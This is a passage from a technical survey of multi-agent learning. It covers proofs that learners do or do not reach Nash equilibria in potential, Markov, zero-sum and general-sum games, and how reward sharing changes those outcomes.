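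Two of the strategy pairs the paper lists do not meet its own definition of an equilibrium. When both agents value gain, it lists tit-for-tat against constant defection, but the defector averages 3.3 per round and would average 5.7 by always cooperating. When the reactive agent values equality and the other values gain, it lists "mostly cooperate" against constant cooperation, but the cooperator could raise its average from 5.7 to 6 by always defecting. The other pairs listed for those two cases do meet the definition, so the reported pattern of cooperation and defection still holds.

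A more serious limit is that the results depend on which strategies the agents can use. Allowing one agent to react to the past removed most of the equilibria for equality, and a larger set of strategies could change the results again. The outcome also depends on how the designer turns a value into a score. A measure of equality that also gave higher scores for higher earnings would rule out mutual defection. Montes and Sierra leave open the conditions under which an alignment equilibrium exists. Nash's theorem answers part of this question. It guarantees an equilibrium for any payoffs, including average alignment scores, as long as the agents have finitely many strategies and may randomise among them.

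In a later paper, *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) treat alignment as a property of the rules a designer imposes on the agents. They search for the rules under which outcomes best serve a chosen value, and their example is a simulated society that collects and redistributes taxes. The method works both with agents that simply obey and with agents that make complex decisions of their own.

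## Proofs that learning reaches a Nash equilibrium

Finding a game's equilibria doesn't show whether learning agents will reach them, and researchers have proved that they do for only a few classes of games. Each proof assumes that the agents use a particular learning rule and have particular information. The proofs also use different definitions of convergence. Some show that the agents' strategies settle at an equilibrium. Others show only that the average of their strategies over time approaches an equilibrium, or that the agents reach an approximate equilibrium at some point in training and may then leave it.

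### Potential games

A game is a potential game if some function of the agents' actions, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's own reward whenever that agent alone switches action. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always raises an agent's reward by 1, so the number of defectors is a potential.

Suppose the agents take turns, and each switches to a different action only if this raises its own reward given what the others are doing. Every switch raises the potential, so no combination of actions can occur twice. There are finitely many combinations, so the switching must stop. It stops where no agent can gain by switching alone, which is a Nash equilibrium without randomisation. An agent needs to know how its own reward would change, but not the others' rewards or the potential.

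Agents may never reach an equilibrium if they don't take turns. Suppose two agents each choose left or right, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Their rewards are identical, so the reward itself is a potential. But if they start mismatched and both switch at once, they are still mismatched, and this can go on forever.

In fictitious play, agents don't take turns. Each agent counts the others' past actions and plays a best response to the observed frequencies. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011) explain in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* that these frequencies converge to an equilibrium in potential games, although the actions themselves may not converge. In the matching game, agents that start mismatched and switch whenever the counts are tied will mismatch in every round. Their frequencies approach one half for each side, which is an equilibrium. Agents who randomised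 with these probabilities would match half the time, but these agents never earn anything.

Reward sharing preserves a potential if the original game has one. In a potential game, agent i's reward is the potential Φ plus a term Uᵢ that depends only on the other agents' actions. Putting Rᵢ = Φ + Uᵢ into the sharing formula shows that the shared game has the potential

Φ′ = Φ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · (U₁ + … + Uₙ).

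In the prisoner's dilemma, this function equals (4s − 3) times the number of defectors, plus a constant. Its highest point moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation as s falls below 3/4, and agents that take turns improving their rewards end up there. The argument requires every agent to share the same fraction of its reward, so the congestion games in which Hoefer and Skopalik found no equilibrium without randomisation must involve agents with different degrees of altruism.

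Full sharing creates a potential even if the original game has none, namely the average reward that every agent then receives.

### Markov potential games

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to games with changing states. In a Markov potential game, whenever one agent alone changes its policy, its return changes by exactly as much as one shared function of all the agents' policies.

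In their main theorem, all agents update at once, and each follows the gradient of its own return with respect to its own policy. In a Markov potential game, this is also the gradient of the potential. Together, the updates therefore form one gradient ascent step on the potential, which raises it if the step is small enough. Once the potential has almost stopped rising, no agent can gain much from a small change to its policy. With the others' policies fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem. If the starting states cover the whole state space, a policy that no small change can improve is optimal in that problem, so the agents are near a Nash equilibrium.

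The upper bound on the number of updates needed is proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the tolerance of the approximate equilibrium. If the agents have to estimate their gradients from sampled play, the bound is proportional to 1/δ⁶, so halving the tolerance multiplies it by 64 instead of 4. With exact gradients, the bound also grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁵, where γ is the discount factor, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about 100,000 times larger, other things equal. Learning may take far fewer updates than these bounds.

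The theorem guarantees that some joint policy reached during learning is an approximate equilibrium, but not that the last one is. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that the policies converge, though without giving a rate, if agents use natural policy gradient, a variant of policy gradient that rescales each step according to how much it changes the action probabilities.

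Identical rewards always qualify, so full sharing always produces a Markov potential game. The formula for Φ′ also applies to Markov potential games, because returns are sums of rewards. But a game can be a potential game in every state without being a Markov potential game. In one of Leonardos and colleagues' examples, agent A gets 2 in one state and agent B gets 2 in the other, whatever they do. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the state changes if their picks differ. The actions don't affect the immediate rewards, so each state on its own is a potential game. But the agents want to be in different states, so they are playing matching pennies over which state comes next.

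Partial sharing removes the conflict here only when s is exactly 1/2. Agent A would get 2s in its favourite state and 2(1 − s) in the other, so it still prefers its favourite at any s above 1/2.

### Agents that see only part of the state

These proofs assume that every agent observes the full state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) drops this assumption and proves convergence for agents that see only their own observations, actions and rewards and never communicate.

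Each agent treats a window of its most recent observations and actions as the state. All agents hold their policies fixed for many episodes while each uses its own data to estimate how its windows follow one another and what rewards its actions bring. Each then moves its policy only a small step towards the best response, because agents that jumped all the way could cycle. With high probability, one of the resulting joint policies is an approximate equilibrium, even if a deviating agent can remember the entire past. The data required does not grow exponentially with the number of agents.

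The assumptions are strong. The game must have a potential at each step, which full sharing guarantees. Old observations must quickly lose their relevance, and every observation must have some minimum probability in every state. The agents' policies must also visit the windows that a best response would visit. The most restrictive assumption is that each agent's actions can affect the others' rewards but not their states. Commons Harvest violates this assumption because an agent that picks an apple removes it for the others. Jordan and Kamgarpour's test cases are transmission over a shared channel and cooperative navigation on a grid.

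### Two-player zero-sum games

Convergence proofs also exist for the opposite case, in which one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose two agents play such a game repeatedly using no-regret learning, so that each one's average reward ends up at most r below that of the best single action in hindsight. Let v be agent 1's average reward, which makes agent 2's average −v. The best action in hindsight is the best response to the partner's average strategy. Agent 1 can therefore earn at most v + r against agent 2's average strategy, and agent 2 can earn at most −v + r against agent 1's. If both use their average strategies, their rewards sum to zero, so the gains they could make by deviating sum to at most

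(v + r) + (−v + r) = 2r.

As r shrinks, the average strategies approach an equilibrium. The proof works because v cancels, which would not happen in a general game. It also does not apply to the latest strategies, which in matching pennies can keep circling while their average approaches equal odds of heads and tails.

*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) credits Daskalakis and colleagues and Sayin and colleagues with proving that independent policy-gradient and Q-learning methods converge in two-player zero-sum Markov games. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) describes results in which the latest policies also converge. These results use modified learning rules that reward randomness and treat the last update as a prediction of the next.

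Sharing has almost no effect on a two-player zero-sum game. The agents' rewards have no common part, so sharing only multiplies them by 2s − 1. The equilibria stay the same at every s above 1/2, and at 1/2 all rewards are zero. The two-state example behaves this way because its rewards always add up to 2.

Some learning rules converge both in zero-sum games and in games where all agents have identical rewards. *Finite-horizon Approximations and Episodic Equilibrium for Stochastic Games* (2023) cites a 2005 proof by Leslie and Collins that a form of Q-learning does so in repeated two-agent games. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) identifies policy-gradient rules that converge in both zero-sum and fully cooperative Markov games, without the agents knowing which kind they are in. These results do not imply convergence for partly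 shared rewards, which usually combine a common part with an opposed part.

### Nash-Q learning

*Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) tries to cover general Markov games with a method called Nash-Q learning. Each agent estimates the value of every joint action for itself and for every other agent. In each state, these estimates form a one-round game, called a stage game. Ordinary Q-learning sets the value of the next state to the agent's highest estimate there, while Nash-Q uses the agent's payoff at a Nash equilibrium of that state's stage game. Each agent needs far more information than in independent learning, because it must observe everyone's actions and rewards, and it must also compute an equilibrium at every update.

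The proof requires every stage game that arises during learning to have one of two kinds of equilibrium, which *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) defines formally. At a global optimum, every agent gets the highest reward that any joint strategy could give it. At a saddle equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its own strategy, and no agent loses if the others change theirs.

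The prisoner's dilemma meets this requirement at every level of sharing. When s is above 3/4, mutual defection is a saddle equilibrium, because a defector gains if its partner switches to cooperating. When s is below 3/4, mutual cooperation is a global optimum. Chicken without sharing has neither a saddle equilibrium nor a global optimum, because each agent would most like to be the lone defector, and a lone defector loses everything if its partner also defects. Mutual cooperation becomes a global optimum in chicken when s is below 2/3. With full sharing, the best joint action is always a global optimum.

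*Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* used a counterexample to show a flaw in the original 1998 proof, and introduced stronger assumptions to repair it. The agents must also agree on which equilibrium to use in their updates. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that learning can diverge if the agents choose different equilibria.

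The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Hu and Wellman tested the method in two small grid games whose stage games did not meet them. The method always converged in the game with a single set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the one with three.

### Rewards that are only nearly shared

Full sharing guarantees a potential, but it is not obvious that almost full sharing gives almost the same behaviour, because small changes in rewards can completely change how agents learn. Candogan and colleagues give the following example, where θ is a small number.

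| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

If θ is 0.01, agents that take turns improving end up at B, B and stay there. If θ is −0.01, the row agent switches from B to A when both are at B, the column agent then does the same, and they cycle through all four outcomes forever. At one point in the cycle an agent can gain 2 by switching, so the agents don't even stay near an equilibrium.

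Candogan and colleagues prove that such large failures cannot happen close to a potential game. They define the distance d between two games as the largest difference in what any agent gains by switching its own action. If a game has h joint actions and is within d of a potential game, turn-taking agents end up among approximate equilibria with a tolerance of at most d times h. This guarantee can be weak. In the quality game from the previous section, which has 64 joint actions, using the common part as the potential gives a tolerance of about 5 even at s = 0.51, while one step in quality is worth 1.

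Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, do the same for Markov games. They allow the change in an agent's return to differ from the change in the potential by up to α. Every Markov game with finitely many states and actions fits this definition for some α, so the result is informative only when α is small. One of their examples is a team whose members each have a personal reward of at most κ per step, positive or negative, on top of a common reward. Partial sharing fits this description exactly. The common reward is the group average, and the personal part is at most

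κ = (s − 1/n) · (largest gap between an agent's original reward and the mean of the others').

Guo and colleagues prove that α is at most 2κ/(1 − γ)². For the repeated prisoner's dilemma with s = 0.55 and γ = 0.9, κ is 0.2 and the bound is 40, which rules out nothing because returns in this game lie between 10 and 30. A more direct argument gives a tighter bound. The personal part raises or lowers any return by at most κ/(1 − γ), so a change of policy can alter that part by at most 2κ/(1 − γ), which is 4 here, or 0.4 per step. Guo and colleagues' numerical estimates of α also grow much more slowly with γ than their formula does.

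When rewards are almost fully shared, the cooperative outcome is therefore always close to being an equilibrium. The potential here is the return from the group's average reward, and any joint policy that maximises it is an approximate equilibrium with tolerance α. *NePPO* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on this result. The method searches for a function that approximates every agent's incentives and trains the agents as a team to maximise it, which gives an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

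The behaviour of independent learners is less certain. Guo and colleagues bound the agents' exploitability averaged over training, assuming that the agents know the exact values of their actions. As training continues, one version of their bound levels off at an amount proportional to the fourth root of α, so halving that amount requires α to fall by a factor of 16. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) assumes much less information, with each agent seeing only its own realised costs in one continuous run. Apart from terms that never vanish, average exploitability after T steps then falls at least as fast as roughly T^(−2/15). At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes about 30 million times as many steps. The proof therefore shows that learning works in principle, but it cannot explain success in a training run of ordinary length.

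### Which equilibrium the agents reach

The equilibrium that learners reach may not be a good one. A potential can have several peaks, and Leonardos and colleagues point out that gradient learners may stop at a lower one. In the following stag hunt, unlike the earlier one, a hare hunter always gets 3.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

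It is an equilibrium for both agents to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Sharing doesn't change the rewards when both agents hunt the same animal. If only one agent hunts stag, it gets 3(1 − s) and its partner gets 3s. An agent that leaves the stag equilibrium therefore drops from 4 to 3s, and one that leaves the hare equilibrium drops from 3 to 3(1 − s), so both equilibria are strict for every s from 1/2 to 1.

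If the partner hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag earns more than hunting hare by

4q + 3(1 − s)(1 − q) − 3sq − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3s.

Suppose both agents start with the same probability of hunting stag and follow the slope of their own expected reward. They reach the good equilibrium, where both hunt stag, if that probability is above 3s/4, and the hare equilibrium if it is below. The threshold falls from 3/4 without sharing to 3/8 with full sharing. If the starting probability were equally likely to take any value, full sharing would raise the chance of reaching the good equilibrium from 25% to 62.5%. The chance rises gradually with sharing, without the sudden change seen in the prisoner's dilemma, and even full sharing does not make the good equilibrium certain.

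Game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant because both agents earn more there than at the other equilibrium. An equilibrium of a symmetric two-action game is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice against a partner that is equally likely to take either action. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant when 3s/4 > 1/2, or s > 2/3. At lower values of s, the stag equilibrium is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant. Untrained agents often start by choosing at random. Two such agents would learn to hunt hare unless each gave away more than a third of its reward.

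Continued exploration has a similar effect. In logit learning, one agent at a time reconsiders and chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(reward/τ), so a lower τ means less exploration. Candogan and colleagues report that in potential games, as τ approaches zero, the agents spend almost all their time where the potential is highest. The stag hunt's potential is 4 − 3s when both hunt stag, 3s when both hunt hare, and 0 otherwise, so the switch again comes at s = 2/3. The potential at each equilibrium is also the reward an agent loses by leaving it alone. Without sharing, an agent loses 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium, so accidental moves take the pair towards hare more often than away from it. Garrido-Merchán describes this tendency to favour risk-dominant over payoff-dominant equilibria as a general feature of noisy independent learning.

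### Bad equilibria when all rewards are common

With full sharing, the stag equilibrium is also the safer one for two agents, but not for larger groups. Suppose n agents catch a stag, worth 4 to each, only if all of them hunt it, while a hare is still worth 3 to the agent that catches it. Hunting stag is then better than hunting hare if the probability that all the others hunt stag is above 3s/4. If every agent starts with the same probability of hunting stag, the group reaches the stag equilibrium only if that probability exceeds the following values.

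| Number of agents | No sharing | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

Ten agents with identical rewards need as favourable a start as two selfish ones to learn to hunt stag. If all ten begin by choosing at random, then for any one agent, the other nine all hunt stag in only one round in 512 on average. In the remaining rounds, an agent adds 0.3 to the shared reward by hunting hare and nothing by hunting stag. Each agent therefore learns to hunt hare, and the group settles at an average reward of 3 when it could have had 4, even though the agents' interests never conflict.

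Logit learning would eventually correct this, because with common rewards the potential is the reward itself, which is highest at the best outcome. But it can take extremely long. With ten agents and τ = 0.1, an agent in a group of hare hunters picks stag about 5% of the time when it reconsiders. The tenth agent gains by hunting stag only once the other nine are all doing so, which takes about a trillion reconsiderations on average.

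When agents are selfish, exploration can also eliminate the good equilibrium, in which everyone hunts stag. Suppose ten agents all intend to hunt stag but choose between stag and hare at random 10% of the time. For any one agent, the probability that the other nine all hunt stag is then 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. A selfish agent needs a probability of at least 0.75 to hunt stag, so it does better hunting hare. With full sharing, the required probability is 0.075, so everyone hunting stag remains an equilibrium.

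A central planner could avoid these difficulties by selecting the best joint action. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating a common-reward game as a single planning problem preserves the best achievable value but does not settle which of several optimal joint actions separate agents should choose. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, present a variant of Q-learning, designed for this purpose, that provably reaches the best joint policy in Markov games with common interests. Each agent learns from its own actions and the full state. Earlier guarantees of this kind required games without changing states, an explicit coordination mechanism, or agents that share their actions with one another.

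## Proofs that learning can miss Nash equilibria

Learners can keep moving forever even when their average strategies converge to an equilibrium. Matching pennies is the simplest example.

### Matching pennies with shared rewards

Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, and agent 1 wins if the coins match. Agent 1 shows heads with probability 1/2 + x and agent 2 with probability 1/2 + y, so the equilibrium is at x = y = 0. Agent 1's expected reward is 4xy and agent 2's is −4xy, and sharing multiplies both by 2s − 1. If each agent follows the slope of its own expected reward, then

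x changes at the rate 4(2s − 1)y, and y changes at the rate −4(2s − 1)x.

This motion is always at right angles to the line between the equilibrium and the agents' current position, so they circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. Over a full lap, each agent shows heads half the time, which is why the averages converge. Sharing slows the agents without changing their path, to half speed at s = 3/4 and a tenth at s = 0.55. At s = 1/2, all rewards are zero, so the agents stop wherever they are.

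Learning algorithms take steps of a finite size, and a straight step along a circle ends slightly outside it, so the agents spiral outwards. With a step size of 0.01, a pair that starts 0.1 from the equilibrium reaches the edge of the strategy space after about 2,000 updates without sharing, 8,000 at s = 3/4 and 200,000 at s = 0.55.

Sharing can end the cycling if the agents also have a common interest. Suppose both get a bonus of 1 whenever the coins match. Before sharing, a match then gives agent 1 a reward of 2 and agent 2 a reward of 0, while a mismatch gives them −1 and 1. After sharing, agent 2 gets 2(1 − s) from a match and 2s − 1 from a mismatch, so it prefers to match when s is below 3/4. Both heads and both tails then become strict equilibria, and the learners settle at one of them. Their combined reward rises from an average of 1 per round to 2.

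Choosing at random with equal odds is an equilibrium of this game on both sides of the threshold, so knowing that equilibrium doesn't help to predict whether the agents will cycle or coordinate. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. At an equilibrium in which every agent randomises over all its actions, each agent is indifferent between them. It would still be indifferent if all its rewards changed sign, so the same strategies are also an equilibrium of a game in which that agent's preferences are reversed. When two agents have three actions each, any equilibrium of this kind is shared by at least 64 essentially different games.

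### Shapley's game

Averaging does not always rescue the prediction. Lloyd Shapley devised the following game to show that fictitious play can fail to converge.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **3** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both agents choose each action with equal probability and receive an average reward of 1. Whenever their actions differ, one agent gets 2 and the other gets 1. The agent getting 1 can switch to an action that swaps the two rewards, which gives the other agent a reason to switch. These best responses cycle through all six outcomes in which the actions differ and never reach the outcomes in which both agents get 0.

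Daskalakis, Frongillo and colleagues studied this game with multiplicative weights, a no-regret method, in *On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria*. After each round, an agent multiplies each action's probability by (1 + ε) raised to the reward that the action would have earned, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Here ε is the learning rate. If both agents learn at the same rate and start with identical strategies, they converge to the equilibrium, but if they start with different strategies, even their average strategies fail to converge.

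For each of the three actions, the proof takes the ratio of one agent's probability of playing it to the other's. The gap between the largest and smallest ratios, on a logarithmic scale, grows in every round. Eventually each agent plays almost entirely one action at a time, and it stays on each action at least 1.8 times as long as on the one before. The latest action therefore always has a large weight in the agent's average play, so the average keeps swinging. Daskalakis and colleagues report similar failures when agents see only their partner's sampled actions, or only the reward of the action they took.

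Missing the equilibrium doesn't hurt these agents as a group. They choose different actions nearly all the time, so together they earn almost the game's maximum of 3 per round, compared with 2 at the equilibrium. Sharing rewards doesn't bring them back to the equilibrium. If we repeat the proof's calculation with shared rewards, the gap still grows at every s from 1/2 to 1. The cycle of best responses also continues at every s above 1/2. At full sharing (s = 1/2), every pair of different actions gives both agents 1.5, so neither has a reason to switch actions.

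### Learners that do not know each other's rewards

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) traces such failures to a lack of information. A learning rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustment can depend on everyone's current strategies and its own rewards, but not on the other agents' rewards. Independent learners are uncoupled. The paper proves that no uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that use current strategies but not past ones, and it doesn't assume that the agents try to increase their rewards.

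One of their examples has three agents in a circle, each with two actions. Each agent wants to choose a different action from the next agent. It gets 0 if their actions match. If they differ, it gets either 1 or a number aᵢ close to 1, depending on which agent chose which action. At equilibrium, each agent's probabilities must make the agent before it indifferent between its two actions, so they depend on that agent's rewards.

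If every aᵢ is 1, all three agents choose with equal odds at equilibrium. If agent 3's rewards then change slightly, agent 1's equilibrium odds also change slightly, while the other two agents still choose with equal odds. A convergent rule must keep agent 1's odds fixed at this new equilibrium. But agent 1's rule cannot depend on agent 3's rewards, so it must also keep agent 1's odds fixed at the same point in the original game, even though they are not the equilibrium odds there. The same argument applies to agents 2 and 3, so when only one agent's odds differ from equilibrium, its rule doesn't correct them.

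Near the equilibrium, the agents' motion is approximately linear, and the diagonal entries of the matrix describing it, which represent each agent's self-correction, are all zero. The rates at which disturbances grow or shrink must then sum to zero, so the disturbances cannot all shrink, and the learning rule cannot reliably return the agents to the equilibrium.

Full reward sharing supplies the missing information because it gives every agent the same reward. Partial sharing does not, even though each agent's reward then depends partly on the others' rewards. For every s above 1/n, the sharing formula can be inverted, so any game, including the counterexample, is the shared version of some other game. The conflict in that original game would have to be larger, however. For two agents to face a stake of 1 in matching pennies after sharing at s = 0.51, the original stake would have to be 50.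 Partial sharing therefore weakens the conflict in any particular game but does not guarantee convergence in all games.

Memory also helps only to a limited extent. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study agents that also keep internal estimates, for example of how their rewards are changing. In matching pennies, agents that react to a forecast of their rewards spiral in to the equilibrium instead of circling it. For any game with an isolated equilibrium in which all actions have positive probability, some rule of this type converges to that equilibrium from nearby. But for every such rule, there is also a game with a single equilibrium to which the rule fails to converge. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) extends the convergence result to other families of learning rules.

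### What no-regret learning guarantees

Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules can reach weaker kinds of equilibrium, in which the agents' actions are correlated. No-regret learning leads to the weakest standard kind, the coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a distribution over joint actions in which no agent would gain by switching to one fixed action.

The proof considers how often each joint action occurs over many rounds. An agent's average reward is its expected reward under these frequencies, and they also determine what a fixed action would have earned on average against the others. If no agent has regret, no fixed action would have earned it more, so the frequencies form a coarse correlated equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium also requires the agents to choose independently, and learners that respond to the same history can easily fail to do so. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis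 and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, stress that this result about average play is the only precise conclusion that holds in every game.

Coarse correlated equilibria can be better than Nash equilibria. If two agents divided their time equally among the six outcomes of Shapley's game in which their payoffs differ, each would average 1.5, while an agent that switched to any fixed action would average 1. But coarse correlated equilibria can also include behaviour that no sensible agent would choose. Suppose two agents each choose left or right, and also whether to be careful or careless. Both get 1 if they choose the same side, and a careful agent gets an extra 0.4 for itself. Being careless is strictly dominated, since an agent always earns 0.4 more by being careful, whichever side it chooses.

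Now suppose that both agents are always careless but switch sides together, left in one round and right in the next. Each earns 1 per round. A best fixed action, such as careful and left, would earn 1.4 in half the rounds and 0.4 in the other half, an average of 0.9. Neither agent has any regret, although each could have earned 0.4 more in every round by being careful on the same side. With sharing, a careful agent keeps 0.4s of the extra reward, so careless actions remain dominated, and the agents still have no regret.

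Piliouras and colleagues prove that this can happen in well-studied classes of games, including congestion games with linear costs. They construct no-regret algorithms that have every agent play a strictly dominated action in every round, even though regret vanishes at the fastest standard rate. In the example above, such an algorithm could follow the alternating pattern as long as its partner does and switch to an ordinary no-regret method if the partner stops.

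These algorithms were chosen to produce the failure. Multiplicative weights would soon stop choosing careless actions, because "careful and left" earns 0.4 more than "careless and left" in every round and so becomes relatively more probable. The result therefore shows how little the no-regret guarantee rules out, but not that ordinary learners choose dominated actions.

A stronger standard, no swap regret, requires that an agent could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another action. This excludes dominated actions but doesn't ensure that the agents settle. Piliouras and colleagues construct games with six agents and two actions each in which a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights meets this standard while the strategies move chaotically. The chaos requires exactly symmetric starting points, which a random start has zero probability of producing. In their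 simulations, slight asymmetries led to various repeating cycles instead.

### Why only strict equilibria attract learners

The standard family of no-regret methods is follow the regularised leader, which includes multiplicative weights. Each agent scores every action by the total reward that action would have earned so far. It then chooses the probabilities that maximise its expected score minus a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. Flokas and colleagues prove that, in continuous time, only strict equilibria can be both stable and attracting under these methods. Earlier work had proved the converse, that every strict equilibrium is both stable and attracting.

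Their proof follows a set of possible starting scores as the agents learn. The rate at which an action's score grows depends on what the other agents do and not on the agent's own scores, so the set can stretch and bend but its volume cannot change. At an equilibrium where every agent randomises over all its actions, the differences between scores are finite, so the set would have to shrink for all of it to converge there. At a strict equilibrium, the best action's lead can grow without limit, so the strategies can converge while the set of scores keeps its volume. Further arguments rule out the remaining equilibria that are not strict.

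*Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) extends the equivalence to algorithms that learn in discrete rounds, even when agents observe only their own rewards. In this setting, agents that start near a strict equilibrium converge to it with a probability that can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

In the quality game with s between 1/2 and 3/4, every tie, including the worst, therefore attracts learners that start close enough to it. At full sharing, only the best tie is strict. Any small chance that the partner chooses a higher quality then makes a higher choice worthwhile, so learners near the worst tie move away from it.

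### Equilibria that repel learners

The price of anarchy depends on the worst equilibrium, which learners may never reach. Piliouras and colleagues examine the congestion games used to prove that the price of anarchy can reach 2.5 when costs are linear. They show that the worst equilibrium in these games is unstable and in one case repels learners from every direction.

The three drivers from the altruism example illustrate this if every road's delay equals the number of drivers on it. Each driver's delay is 2 if all take the short route and 5 if all take the long one. A driver who switches alone from the long route still has a delay of 5, so everyone taking the long route is an equilibrium, though the driver loses nothing by switching. If either of the other two drivers has any chance of taking the short route, the short route is strictly better for the third. All three learners therefore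 move away from the bad equilibrium.

Sharing changes this. A driver who leaves the long route alone saves nothing and adds 1 to the others' combined delay. With even a little sharing, the switch makes the driver worse off, so the bad equilibrium becomes strict and attracts learners near it. However, they have to be very near. If all three start with the same probability of taking the long route, they get stuck there only if that probability is above

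(3 + 5s)/(4 + 4s).

Altruism can cause its worst-case harm in this game, but drivers avoid it from 98.7% of starting points at s = 0.9 and from 87.5% at full sharing, which is s = 1/3 for three agents. Drivers who start by choosing at random find the short route at every level of sharing.

Large learning steps can also make a good equilibrium unstable, even in a potential game. Piliouras and colleagues study a large population of drivers choosing between two identical roads, where the delay on each road is its number of drivers raised to a power p. At equilibrium, half the drivers take each road. If the drivers learn too quickly, most of them crowd onto whichever road was faster, then most switch to the other. The average delay can approach 2^p times the lowest possible, which is twice for p = 1 and 16 times for p = 4. For multiplicative weights with 100 drivers, the equilibrium is stable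 only if the step size ε is below about 0.04 for p = 1 and 0.00000008 for p = 4. Convergence proofs avoid this problem by assuming small enough steps.

### Policy gradient in linear-quadratic games

Learning in small steps does not always lead agents to a Nash equilibrium. In *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) study agents that jointly steer a system such as a moving vehicle. The system's state is a list of numbers, and the next state is a linear function of the current state and every agent's control input. At each step, each agent receives a penalty that grows with the square of the state and of its own input. An agent's policy multiplies the state by a matrix, and policy gradient adjusts the entries of that matrix.

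With one agent, policy gradient finds the best policy, and gradient methods also converge in the two-agent zero-sum version. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that with general costs, all the gradients vanish only at Nash equilibria, so the learners cannot stop anywhere else. But an equilibrium can be a saddle, which attracts the agents' policies from some directions and repels them in others. The starting points near a saddle from which the agents converge to it have zero total volume, so agents with random starting policies almost surely miss it.

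The researchers looked for such cases by generating two-agent games with a two-number state. For each setting of the costs and controls, they drew 1,000 random systems, computed an equilibrium of each, and checked whether it was a saddle. Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the equilibria were saddles. The proportion was at least 5% in two sets of searches that varied the agents' costs, but the researchers found no saddles in a third set, which varied how one agent's input affects the state. These findings are hard to reconcile because the third set shares settings with the other two.

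In two of the games with a saddle, the researchers started the agents close to the equilibrium and trained them with a step size of 0.05. Both pairs moved away from it and settled into cycles. Unlike in matching pennies, their average policies over a cycle did not equal the equilibrium. A game with three agents also produced a cycle.

The agents in these games have partly different goals because one agent's cost depends mostly on the second number in the state and the other's depends mostly on the first. With full sharing, both would descend the same cost function, and sufficiently small gradient steps on a single function cannot cycle. The experiments do not vary the degree of sharing, so how much sharing would stop the cycles is an open question.

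### The impossibility theorem and its revision

All these results concern particular families of learning rules. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no rule, even one that uses all the agents' rewards, can converge in every game under a demanding definition of convergence. The proof uses this game.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
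| **1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine outcomes are equilibria. Written as (row, column), they are (1, 1), (3, 1), (3, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 3). Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in only one agent's action, and that agent is indifferent between the two. All mixtures between neighbouring outcomes are also equilibria, so together these equilibria form a closed loop.

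The theorem covers deterministic, continuous rules, in either discrete or continuous time, that never move away from a Nash equilibrium. It also requires a continuous function that decreases along every path outside the equilibria and has the same value at all connected equilibria. If such a rule existed, the whole space of joint strategies would flow into a thin band around the loop, and the band would need to have the same basic shape as the space. This is impossible because the band has a hole and the space doesn't.

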